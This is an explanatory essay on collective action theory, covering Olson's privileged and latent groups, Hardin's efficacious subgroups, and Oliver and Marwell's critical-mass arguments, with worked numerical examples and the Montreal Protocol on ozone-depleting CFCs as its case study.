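# Privileged groups, unequal members and critical mass: does a dominant actor explain collective action?

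## Collective goods, free riding and the ozone treaty

Collective action is the joint effort of several people, firms or states to obtain something they all want. Theories of collective action try to explain why some groups succeed while others, whose members have just as much to gain, do not. Protecting the ozone layer is one of the best-known successes. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and 198 parties have since ratified it. The United States pressed hard for the treaty, and the American company DuPont was the largest maker of the chemicals. Theorists might call either one a dominant actor, meaning a state or firm much larger than the others in its group. It is disputed whether either explains the treaty's success, or whether the group would have succeeded without a dominant actor.

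### Why members of a group hold back

A collective good, which economists more often call a public good, is one that nobody can withhold from any member of a group once one member has it. National defence is the usual example, and clean air is another. People can contribute to such a good by giving something up, as volunteers for military service do, or by restraining themselves, as factory owners do when they limit pollution. Protecting the ozone layer mostly requires restraint.

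The members of the group get the good whether or not they help provide it, so each of them can free ride, or enjoy a collective good without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which this temptation may become serious: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others do; a member probably gives up more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution; and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's.

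Suppose that five states can each make one cut in their pollution. A state that makes the cut pays 10, and all five states, including that one, gain 6 each. Each cut therefore brings the group 30 at a cost of 10. The table shows the net result for any one state, depending on how many of the other four cut their pollution.

| | No others cut | 1 other cuts | 2 others cut | 3 others cut | 4 others cut |
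|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state cuts | −4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| This state holds back | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

In every column the state does better by 4 if it holds back, because it would spend 10 and recover only 6. A state that considers only its own net result will therefore hold back. If all five do so, each ends up with 0, although each would have had 20 if all had contributed. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each member does better by holding back whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone contributed than if no one did. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player could do better by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this example is for all five to hold back.

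A free rider problem can occur without any free riding, because if nobody contributes, there is no good to free ride on. It can also occur when some members contribute but provide less of the good than would be best for the group as a whole. We therefore need to know whether a group got its good, how much of it the group got, and who contributed.

Not every free rider problem is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of policing. Where millions of people already pay for a police force, one person may gain by not paying. Where there is no police force, the same person may gain by joining a local patrol, since the extra safety is worth the effort. The best choice depends on how much others are already doing, unlike in the table above. A large state could be in the same position, willing to act if nobody else will but preferring to leave the work to others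 if they start first.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial chemicals that contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, to blow foam, and to clean metal and electronic parts. CFCs appealed to manufacturers partly because they react with hardly anything at ground level, but the same property allows them to do harm higher up. According to *20 Questions and Answers*, a guide from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), CFCs do not dissolve readily in rain, so they build up in the lower atmosphere until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, the layer that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. CFC-12, one of the two most abundant CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years.

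About 90% of the world's ozone is in the stratosphere. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule instead of two, and it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that damages living things. There is very little of it: at ground level, all the ozone in the atmosphere would make a layer about three millimetres thick. When CFCs reach the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them up, and their chlorine goes into more reactive gases. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

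Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the reaction. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up. The loss is far worse over Antarctica, where clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter turn much more of the chlorine into its reactive form. When the sun returns in spring, it drives the rapid destruction that produces the "ozone hole". With less ozone overhead, more UV-B reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system and harms crops and aquatic life.

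An intact ozone layer is a collective good among states because it covers the whole globe and because CFCs, which circulate for decades, thin it even over countries that never made or used them. A state that gives up CFCs therefore protects everyone and cannot keep the benefit at home. But some benefit more than others. According to UNEP, average ozone loss is smallest in the tropics and largest at high latitudes, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that people with fair skin gain more from protection than people with dark skin. Some states therefore had much more at stake than others before negotiations began.

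### From hypothesis to phase-out

UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* begins in 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs were harming the ozone layer. Governments took eleven years to produce a first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985. It had 26 signatories and provided for research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but it contained no controls. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, records that this disappointed many people. Nobody had expected the hole that opened over Antarctica every spring. Scientists of the British Antarctic Survey published their report of it in May, after the convention was signed, according to a chronology from the University at Albany.

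Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its best-known term limits each party's yearly consumption of the main CFCs (production plus imports minus exports) to 50% of the 1986 level from July 1998. A smaller reduction applies before then (FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, 1990). Governments accepted this before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. *Milestones in the History of Ozone*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gives 1988 as the year it was proved that chlorine and bromine from human activity were responsible.

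The protocol came into force in January 1989. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, due by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They also agreed on a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

In UNEP's projections, the 1987 terms and the London amendment together would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The projected amount begins to fall only once the Copenhagen changes are included. An explanation of the treaty's success therefore has to cover why states kept tightening it as well as why they signed in 1987.

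The ozone treaty has been a success by any ordinary standard. Yearly emissions of ozone-depleting substances from human activity fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022. Had those emissions grown by 3% a year, harmful UV-B at ground level would have roughly doubled by the middle of this century. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals last so long, and UNEP expects chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to return to their 1980 level only in about 2066. The ozone hole can still be large in individual years. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals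 were still at their 2000 peak.

### Few, unequal or privileged

Several explanations fit this record at first sight. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so perhaps the group was small enough to reach an agreement. One country, the United States, also accounted for almost half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, according to an estimate that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). And one firm, DuPont, was large enough that its change of position might have led the rest of the industry to follow.

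The explanations lead to different predictions when circumstances change. If cooperation succeeded because the group was small, a problem with thousands of contributors will probably go unsolved, however large the largest of them is. If it succeeded because one member had enough at stake to act alone, the number of members hardly matters, but a group without such a member will struggle to cooperate. If a handful of early contributors made it worthwhile for the rest to join, a group could do without a single leader as long as enough of its members were willing to begin. If a powerful state pressured and paid the others to cooperate, its power over them matters more than its own stake in the ozone layer.

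These explanations are easy to confuse because writers often fail to distinguish three properties of a group: few members, unequal members, and a member that gains from acting alone.

David Hume made the case for small numbers in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and can see that the whole project will collapse if he fails in his part. A thousand people cannot, he argued, because the plan is too complicated to arrange and each of them looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". With two states in the example above instead of five, a cut still costs 10 and returns only 6 to the state that makes it, but the smaller number changes how one state's decision affects the other. If each expects the other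 to stop cutting as soon as it stops itself, the choice is between cutting together, which leaves each with 2, and a collapse that leaves each with 0, so each does better by cutting.

A group can be unequal without being privileged. Its members may value the good differently or be able to contribute different amounts, and theorists call both kinds of difference heterogeneity. Suppose each cut costs 10, and one of the five states values it at 9 while the other four value it at 5. The first state has the largest stake but would still lose 1 by making a cut alone. Greater resources can even increase the loss. A state that can make ten cuts, and values each at 6 like the others, would spend 100 to gain 60 if it made them all.

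Now suppose the state with the large stake values each cut at 12. A cut costs it 10, so it will make one if nobody else does. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good even if it bears the whole cost. The other four states, which value each cut at 5, still have no reason to contribute, so the group gets only one cut when five would have served it much better. A privileged group does not have to be unequal. If all five states valued a cut at 12, each would make its own cut and there would be no dilemma.

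Keeping these properties apart shows how two of Sunstein's claims about ozone can both be true. Sunstein writes that no nation could solve the problem by itself, or even make much headway against it in the long run, yet the United States had so much to lose that it would have gained by carrying out the treaty's terms alone. A country can gain from a partial remedy even if it bears the whole expense. Sunstein concludes that the Montreal Protocol did not present a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and other key nations stood to gain from unilateral action. The conclusion follows for those nations. But a state with less at stake could still have faced the choice in the table, and the American gain does not explain why such a state would sign.

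Sunstein's comparison with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, is stronger evidence against the idea that size alone is enough. The United States was one of the largest sources of both kinds of pollution, yet it led on ozone and refused to ratify Kyoto. Sunstein attributes the difference to what officials believed about costs and benefits at home. The ozone treaty's benefits to Americans appeared to far exceed its costs even if the United States acted alone, while the most influential analyses suggested that Kyoto would be a net loss for the country even if every party complied.

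## The small-numbers view: Olson's privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson (1965) made the best-known case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, although many political scientists of the time assumed that they would, much as one person pursues a private interest. All the farmers who grow a crop may want a higher price for it, but a farmer who cuts output alone loses sales without raising the price. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Yet his starting condition does not include the number of members.

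### When one member will pay for everything

Olson's model begins with a single member deciding what to do without expecting to influence anyone else. It uses five quantities:

- T is the amount of the collective good that the group gets.
- C is the total cost of that amount.
- V_g is what that amount is worth to the whole group.
- V_i is what it is worth to one member, i.
- F_i is that member's share of the group's gain, or V_i ÷ V_g.

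Olson gives the example of a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. T is the rebate per dollar of property, and V_g is the owners' total saving. An owner who holds a tenth of the property by value has an F_i of 0.1, however many other owners there are.

A member who pays the whole cost ends up with V_i − C, and so gains if V_i is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives Olson's condition:

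F_i > C ÷ V_g

A member will pay the full cost of a collective good, if it must, when its share of the group's gain is worth more than that cost. A group is privileged if at least one member meets this condition for some amount of the good.

Suppose a good is worth 100 to a group and costs 20. A member gains by paying for it alone only if they receive more than 20% of the benefit (20 ÷ 100).

| Group | Largest share | Worth to that member | Net result if it pays the full 20 | Privileged? |
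|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal members | 50% | 50 | +30 | Yes |
| 10 equal members | 10% | 10 | −10 | No |
| 100 members, one with a 30% share | 30% | 30 | +10 | Yes |

Only the group of a hundred has a member willing to pay, although it is ten times as large as the group of ten. Olson's condition depends on the largest share, and the number of members matters only because it affects how large that share is likely to be.

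Even in a privileged group, Olson claimed only a "presumption" that someone will provide the good. Each of the two equal members would rather the other paid, and both might wait. Olson thought they were unlikely to wait forever, since each loses 30 by doing without.

### Why the group gets too little

The condition above settles whether a member will buy any of the good. To find how much it will buy, Olson compared the gain and the cost of a little more:

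F_i × (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT

Here dV_g/dT is the extra gain to the group from a small increase in the good, and dC/dT is the extra cost. The member keeps buying until its own share of the extra gain equals the extra cost. The group would do best to continue until the entire extra gain equals the extra cost, or dV_g/dT = dC/dT. Because F_i is less than 1, the member stops before that point.

Suppose that the groups in the example can buy several units, each worth 100 to the group, and that successive units cost 20, 40, 60, 80 and 120. Any of the groups would do best with four units, which would leave it 200 better off. The member with the 30% share gains 30 from each unit, so it buys only one, and its group ends up 80 better off. Each of the two equal members gains 50 from each unit, so one of them will pay 40 for a second unit, but neither will pay 60 for a third. The pair ends up 140 better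 off, which is closer to the best result but still short of it.

Both conditions are necessary because collective goods often have start-up costs. A group may have to create an organisation before it can obtain anything, which makes the first unit unusually expensive. If start-up costs added 15 to the cost of the first unit in the example, the member with the 30% share would have to pay 35 for a unit worth 30 to it, and would buy nothing.

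The shortfall would disappear if each member paid the same share of the cost of every additional unit as it receives of the benefit, because all members would then want to stop at the same point. The member with the 30% share would pay 24 of the fourth unit's cost of 80 and gain 30, but it would refuse to pay 36 towards the fifth. Under any other division, some member pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, and stops contributing early. Olson therefore argued that a bad division of costs in a voluntary group leads to too little of the good, never too much. He saw the same problem on rented farms where landlord and tenant split the crop but the tenant supplies all the labour and fertiliser. The tenant bears the full cost of extra work but receives only part of the extra crop, so he does less than would be best for the two together.

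### The "exploitation of the great by the small"

In the group of a hundred, the member with the 30% share pays the whole 20 for the first unit and comes out 10 ahead. If the other 99 divide the remaining benefit equally, each receives about 0.7 and pays nothing. The largest member bears all of the cost but gets less than a third of the benefit. Olson called this disproportion the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but he disclaimed any moral judgement.

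The small members do not have to plan this or bargain for it. Once the largest member has bought the amount it wants, each of the others has more than it would have bought for itself. Olson doubted that anyone would believe the largest member if it threatened to stop paying unless the others contributed, since it would lose 10 by stopping while each small member would lose less than 1. A small member also has little to give, so even a successful bargain might not be worth the effort.

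Olson thought the real imbalance would usually be milder. A member that has spent heavily on the good has less money left and is more reluctant to spend again, while those who received it free are better off and may be willing to buy some themselves. Olson wrote in *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, that the largest members still tend to bear a disproportionate burden despite these effects. He thought this could help explain who pays for military alliances.

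Despite this imbalance, the group would not be better off with equal members. If all hundred had a 1% share, nobody would pay 20 for something worth 1 to them, and the group would get nothing. Inequality makes the division of costs more lopsided, but it also makes the group more likely to get the collective good.

### Three kinds of group

Olson sorted groups by what their members have reason to do. A privileged group can get a collective good without any organisation or agreement, because one member will pay for it if nobody else does. Its members may still want an agreement, to spread the cost or to get more of the good than the largest member would buy alone.

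In an intermediate group, no member's share of the benefit is large enough to justify paying the whole cost, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether any one of them is contributing. The ten equal members are an example. Each would gain 10, so none will pay the full 20 alone, but if they split the cost, each pays only 2. To do this they need some coordination, even if it is only a tacit understanding, and Olson's model does not predict whether they will achieve it. In an appendix added in 1971, he allowed that a leader whom the members trust or fear might help by proposing a division of costs that they could not reach by themselves.

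In a latent group, whether any one member contributes does not significantly affect any other member. The others have no reason to react when someone holds back, so no member has a reason to contribute in order to keep the others contributing. Olson concluded that the members would not act, even though he assumed that they all wanted the good and knew how to get it.

A latent group needs what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards for members who contribute or punishments for those who do not. The collective good is not a selective incentive, because members receive it whether or not they contribute. A selective incentive must outweigh the contribution for the member. If the dues are 50, neither a fine of 30 nor a free magazine worth 30 will be enough. Taxation is the clearest example of the use of coercive incentives. Olson pointed out that no major modern state had been able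 to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism.

This led Olson to argue that large lobbies survive as by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons. The members also pay for the lobbying, which is a collective good. American unions could often make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals that they needed. Farm organisations drew members through cooperatives and insurance companies.

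A group is privileged because of its largest share, while a group is latent because its members do not notice one another's contributions. The group of a hundred counts as privileged because one member will buy the first unit. But the other 99 are in much the same position as the members of a latent group, since a payment of a few tenths by any of them would hardly affect anyone. The large member's purchase secures one unit of the good but gives the others no reason to help pay for the remaining three.

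### What small numbers add

There is still a good case that small groups have an advantage, and part of it is arithmetic. In a group of n members, the largest share of the benefit is at least 1/n, because the shares add up to 1. If a good costs a fifth of what it is worth to the group, any group of fewer than five members must be privileged, however its members divide the benefit. A larger group is privileged only if the shares are unequal enough that one member's exceeds a fifth.

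When the good is expensive, even a small group may have no member who gains by paying for it alone. If the good in the example cost 60 instead of 20, each of two equal members would lose 10 by doing so. Any advantage they had over a larger group would have to come from how they dealt with each other.

Noticeability is the most important of these advantages in Olson's account. Suppose the ten equal members are sharing the cost of 20 and one stops paying. The bill for each of the other nine rises from 2 to about 2.2, and they may stop paying as well. If they do, the defector loses a net benefit of 8. A member will therefore keep paying if it expects the others to stop when it does, but not if it expects them to continue. With a thousand equal members, each would pay 0.02, and one default would raise the others' bills by about 0.00002. Nobody would respond to such a small increase, so a member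 could not expect its own default to make the others stop paying.

Group size only partly determines what members notice. Olson defined noticeability by what members actually know, and accepted that a group could make defaults more visible by publicising who had paid. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, likewise argues that politics, technology and culture help determine how many groups in a society are privileged or latent.

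Olson also claimed that even an unselfish person would not contribute to a latent group, because the contribution would have no perceptible effect. He compared such a person to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This claim is less convincing than his argument about selfish members. If the thousand members could buy the good in tiny amounts at the same rate, a contribution of 0.02 would produce benefits worth 0.1 in total. No member would notice their share, but someone who cared about the group's total gain would still have reason to pay.

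Experiments also give some reason to doubt that contributions collapse once each person's share makes little difference. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) tested groups of up to 100 people in the laboratory and found that large groups, in which one person's contribution had almost no effect, could provide a collective good in the same way as small groups in which it had much more. This challenges Olson's account of how people respond to having little influence, but it does not test the cost of organising a new group.

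Small groups also cost less to organize. Before members can share the cost of a good, they must find one another, agree on who pays what, and often employ someone to run the arrangement. Ten members form 45 pairs that might need to reach an agreement, and a hundred form 4,950. Olson accepted that the organizing cost per member may fall as a group grows, but the total rises, and someone has to pay it before the group gets anything. Small groups can still fail at bargaining. A member may hold out for better terms, or carry out a threat to leave so that its next threat is believed.

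Holding out is especially tempting when the good is a higher market price. If firms restrict output to raise the price, they can lose the whole gain to one outsider that expands its sales, so they often need every firm to take part. Olson called the higher price an exclusive good because the firms want fewer rivals to share it with. When the same firms lobby for a tax cut, an outsider's benefit takes nothing from them, and they can usually go ahead without the outsider. A small industry may therefore find it easier to cooperate in politics than in its own market.

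Members of a small group can also watch one another and apply social pressure. A person who leaves the work to friends may lose their respect, and Olson treated this as a selective incentive because it affects only those who don't contribute. He thought social pressure had little force in large groups, where most members are strangers. Farmers even admire the neighbour who produces the most, although that neighbour does more than anyone else to lower the price they all receive. Olson made an exception for large groups made up of small ones, such as federations of local branches, where each branch can put pressure on its own members.

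Repeated dealing strengthens all of this. The political theorist Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, credits Hume with seeing that cooperation depends on how people value future benefits and with partly anticipating Olson on group size. Suppose the ten members need the good every year, and if one defaults, the others cover its share for that year and then stop for good. A defaulter gets 10 once, while a contributor gets 8 every year. Contributing is better as long as a member values next year's gain at a fifth or more of the same gain today. The result is the same for a thousand members because all the amounts shrink in proportion. Repetition favours small groups only because their members are more likely to notice a default and respond to it.

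Olson's evidence that small groups do better does not separate these advantages from the effect of a large share. He cited a study of a bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But organisations may choose small committees when they want something done. He also pointed to American trade associations, which lobby for particular industries and often have only a few dozen members. According to the political scientist V. O. Key, a handful of members bore nearly 50% of the cost in almost half of these associations, which fits a theory about large members at least as well as one about small numbers.

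### Whether the argument is true by definition

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell call the group-size argument "either tautological or wrong". If "large" means that no contribution is noticeable, we can conclude little about groups with many members from the claim that large groups fail. The claim is wrong if "large" means having many members, because some such groups succeed.

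Olson anticipated the first part of this objection. In a long footnote he wrote that he could have defined "small" groups as those that provide themselves with a good and "large" groups as those that do not, but that this would have made the theory impossible to refute. He offered an empirical hypothesis instead, that the goods large groups want usually cost more than they are worth to any one member. He allowed for exceptions, such as a good that benefits millions but is so cheap that one person would buy it anyway. He expected such cases to be rare, and the amount provided to be a minute fraction of what the group should have. He also wrote that if the National Farmers Organization ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory. This small American group was trying to raise prices by persuading farmers to keep their produce off the market.

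The reply answers the charge of tautology, because people can check whether a good costs more than it is worth to the member who values it most. But they do this by finding out how unequal the members are and what the good costs, not by counting the members. They also need to know whether the cost rises with the number who enjoy the good. Oliver and Marwell, following the political scientist Russell Hardin, regard Olson's treatment of that question as the most important flaw in his argument. The group of a hundred in the example is large by any ordinary count, but Olson's hypothesis is false for it because one member gains 30 from a good that costs 20.

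## The unequal-members view: Hardin and the paradox of group size

Hardin set out his criticism in *Collective Action* (1982). He argued that Olson had mixed two classifications. An analytical one sorts groups by what their members have reason to do, and makes them privileged or latent. An empirical one sorts them by how many members they have, and makes them small, intermediate or large. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, Hardin accepted that the two often go together but saw no logical connection between them. If a good is again worth 100 to the group, all four combinations are possible:

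| | One member would pay for the good alone | No member would pay alone |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | 2 equal members, cost 20 | 2 equal members, cost 60 |
| Many members | 100 members, one with a 30% share, cost 20 | 100 equal members, cost 20 |

Hardin called a group latent if no member would pay for the good on their own. His definition includes the pair facing a cost of 60, even though two people would almost certainly notice what each other did. Olson used "latent" only for groups in which nobody notices whether any one member contributes.

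### The efficacious subgroup

Hardin thought that the number of members, n, mattered less than another number, k. An efficacious subgroup is the smallest set of members who would gain by providing the good among themselves even if nobody else contributed, and k is the number of people in it. A privileged group is one in which k is 1. To find k, we can rank the members by how much the good is worth to them and add up their values from the top until the total exceeds the cost. Here are three groups of ten, each of which wants a good that costs 45 and is worth 100 to the whole group:

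| What the good is worth to each member | Largest values needed to exceed 45 | k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50 | 5 |
| 20, 15, 12, 10, 10, 8, 8, 7, 5, 5 | 20 + 15 + 12 = 47 | 3 |
| 55 for one member, 5 for each of the others | 55 | 1 |

The number of members, the cost and the total benefit are the same in all three groups. Only k changes, because the members at the top of an unequal group have above-average stakes, so fewer of them are needed to cover the cost. Inequality lower down does not affect k. In the middle group, the four smallest members could become much more unequal and k would still be 3.

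When k is greater than 1, the members of the subgroup face a free rider problem too. The three largest members of the middle group would gain only 2 between them by buying the good. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 15, and the one who values the good at 12 would lose 3. That member might also refuse to pay, hoping that two of those who value the good at 10 would contribute instead. With a low k, fewer people have to agree, but they may still fail to do so.

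Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, retell Hardin's true story of an industrialist who was willing to pay $27,000 in campaign contributions to lobby for a tax change. The change was worth $15 million to him and a total of $150 million to many other people. He would receive only about 9% of the total benefit, but his contributions would be less than 0.02% of it. Paying made sense if it raised the chance of the change by as little as a fifth of a percentage point, however many others would gain. Oliver and colleagues do not name the industrialist, but his figures match a provision that a US House committee passed in 1975. McDermott (1983), in *The Checkered Career of H. Ross Perot*, reported that the provision would cost the Treasury $165 million a year and was worth $15 million to Perot, a Texan businessman.

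The good's low cost, as well as inequality, helps explain why the industrialist was willing to pay. If 6,000 people had shared the $165 million equally, each would have gained $27,500, so any one of them would have had reason to pay the whole $27,000 cost. Inequality matters more when the good is expensive. Had the lobbying cost $10 million, the industrialist would still have gained by paying for it alone, but no member of an equal group of 17 or more would have.

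### Jointness of supply

Olson's condition for paying alone can be as easy to meet in a large group as in a small one, because new members can reduce each existing member's share of the benefit without reducing the amount that member receives. Suppose two property owners would each gain 50 from a tax rebate, and lobbying for it costs 20. If the same lobbying would also gain 50 for each of another 98 owners, an owner's share falls from 50% to 1%. But the total benefit rises from 100 to 5,000, so the cost falls from 20% of the benefit to 0.4%. An owner who pays the whole cost still gains 30.

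The lobbying has jointness of supply, meaning its cost does not rise with the number of people who enjoy the result. A bridge is the standard example, at least until traffic becomes heavy. Oliver and Marwell stress that what matters is the cost to contributors. Cleaning up pollution costs more if there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up after themselves may not. They point out that Olson wrote in a footnote that most of the goods he studied had a large measure of jointness, yet never discussed how this affected his argument about group size.

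Oliver and Marwell's example of a good without jointness is a university department whose members share all its computer terminals. If half the members want to work at any time, a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. A member of the smaller department who spends $500 of her research grant on a terminal gets a tenth of its time, so the purchase is worthwhile only if she values full access at more than $5,000. In the larger department she gets a hundredth of its time and would have to value access at more than $50,000. Here a larger group does make contributing less worthwhile, as Olson said. Oliver and Marwell doubt that many collective goods are like this, since a good that people use up can usually be locked away. To keep the terminals shared in their example, they had to invent a rule that all terminals must stand in public rooms.

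The result reverses when the cost is fixed. Oliver and Marwell consider the fee for connecting a computer installation to BITNET, an early international network. They assume that one user must pay the whole fee, that only 1 user in 100 has the interest and the funds, and that such users are spread randomly among installations. The chance that an installation with n users has at least one such user is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

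| Users | Average number willing to pay | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100 | 1 | about 60% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% |

The large installation is more likely than the small one to include someone unusual enough to contribute because it has more people, not because its people are more generous.

The large installation is certain to get its connection only if its willing users do not wait for one another to pay, and ten of them might. Suppose the connection is worth 100 to each willing user, the fee is 40, and they all decide at once without consulting. A user who pays is sure to gain 60. Waiting is just as good if there is a 60% chance that someone else will pay. If all willing users pay with the same probability, and it makes waiting exactly as good as paying, nobody will pay 16% of the time when there are two of them and about 36% of the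 time when there are ten. The large installation would still do much better than an installation of ten users, which usually has nobody willing to pay, but it would fail more often than the table suggests.

Waiting matters less when the good is cheap, because in this calculation the chance of failure is never higher than the fee divided by what the connection is worth to a willing user. In Oliver and Marwell's example of a power cut, many people assume somebody else will ring the power company, but somebody nearly always does, and the company gets more calls when the cut affects more people.

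They also cite evidence from American protest in the 1960s. One study of riots found that the size of a city's black population was the best predictor of disorder, and another found that the number of students was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. These studies fit the argument about fixed costs, because a demonstration needs a minimum number of people and a large campus is more likely to have them. But the studies count events, and a large campus can have more demonstrations even if each student is less likely to join one.

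### Why a larger group may need fewer contributors

Oliver and Marwell's most surprising result concerns goods that several people must buy together. The users of a computer facility want a $125 software package that will be available to all of them, and the average user is willing to give $5. If everyone is willing to give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the package, whether the facility has 100 users or 10,000. If some would give more and others less, the most generous can cover the price between them:

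| Users | Everyone would give $5 | Gifts vary evenly around $5 | Most would give little, a few much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

Inequality reduces the number of contributors at every group size, as Hardin's argument implies. Oliver and Marwell added that the number also falls as an unequal group grows, because a larger group has more people at every level of generosity, including the highest, while the price stays at $125. In the last column, the most generous of 100 users would give $12. Among 10,000 users, six would give between $18 and $22, and a seventh has to add only $6 to reach $125.

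Oliver and Marwell report a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $1 for both unequal groups, but the distribution they print for the last column has a standard deviation of about $2.25. The users in that column are therefore more unequal overall, and they also include a few unusually large givers, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributes to the fall from 16 to 7.

None of these groups is privileged. Even the most generous of the 10,000 users would pay less than a fifth of the price, so seven people still have to find one another and agree. Oliver and Marwell also treat the amount each person will give as fixed, so nobody gives less on learning that others are generous. They calculate the smallest number of people in each group who could buy the package, but don't predict that those people will buy it.

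Oliver and Marwell answer Olson's point about organising costs by arguing that these costs depend on how many people contribute, so it may be easier to bring together seven people out of 10,000 than fifteen out of 100. The seven are easier to find if they are already connected. Wealthy people tend to know other wealthy people, activists join the same organisations, and the residents whom a new expressway would harm most live along its route. Oliver and Marwell accept that many interests are shared by people without such connections, and they expect little collective action in those cases.

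Most goods lie between the terminals and the software, with a cost that rises less than in proportion to group size. A larger group does better only if its additional large contributors make up for the additional cost. Almost any inequality is enough for this if the cost rises slightly, but the group has to be very unequal if it rises steeply.

### When the division of wealth matters

Economists usually predict a person's contribution from that person's wealth and what others give. On this approach, inequality sometimes makes no difference. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, built on Peter Warr's result that moving wealth among contributors leaves the total amount of the good unchanged, provided the same people keep contributing. They then asked what happens when the set of contributors changes.

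Suppose four members have a total wealth of 120. Each gives to the collective good until the amount they have left equals the group's total spending on it. A member whose wealth is below that spending gives nothing.

| Wealth of the four members | What they give | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 |
| 26, 34, 30, 30 | 2, 10, 6, 6 | 24 |
| 20, 40, 30, 30 | 0, 15, 5, 5 | 25 |
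| 10, 90, 10, 10 | 0, 45, 0, 0 | 45 |

When 4 units of wealth pass from one member to another, the loser gives 4 less and the gainer gives 4 more. All four members still have 24 left for themselves, and the amount of the good does not change. When 10 units change hands, the loser cannot reduce its contribution by 10, because it was giving only 6. It stops contributing, the other three have more wealth between them, and the total contribution rises to 25. In the last row, one member holds three quarters of the wealth and provides 45 alone.

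Concentrating wealth raises provision here because it moves wealth from members who give nothing to members who contribute. If inequality grows only among the contributors, and all of them keep contributing, the total does not change. Even 45 is less than the 60 that would be best for the group. The three poorer members are also worse off than when wealth was equal, because with these preferences an extra 21 of the good does not make up for having 14 less to spend on themselves.

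The neutrality result holds only if members take one another's gifts as given. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that they must also ignore how their gifts affect the prices of other goods, and proves that if they don't, neutrality can fail even among countries with identical technology, preferences and resources.

### Rising costs without inequality

Large groups may have an advantage even if their members are identical. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled several groups competing for a prize, where each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Other critics of Olson had argued that size helps when every member enjoys the prize in full and hurts when members must divide it. Esteban and Ray added that effort may have a rising marginal cost, so that each extra hour costs a member more than the last. Applied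 to two groups of 10 and 40 members, their model gives the larger group these chances of winning:

| Cost to a member of an extra hour | Members divide the prize | Every member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20% | 50% |
| Rises in proportion to hours already given | 50% | 67% |
| Rises with the square of hours already given | 61% | 72% |

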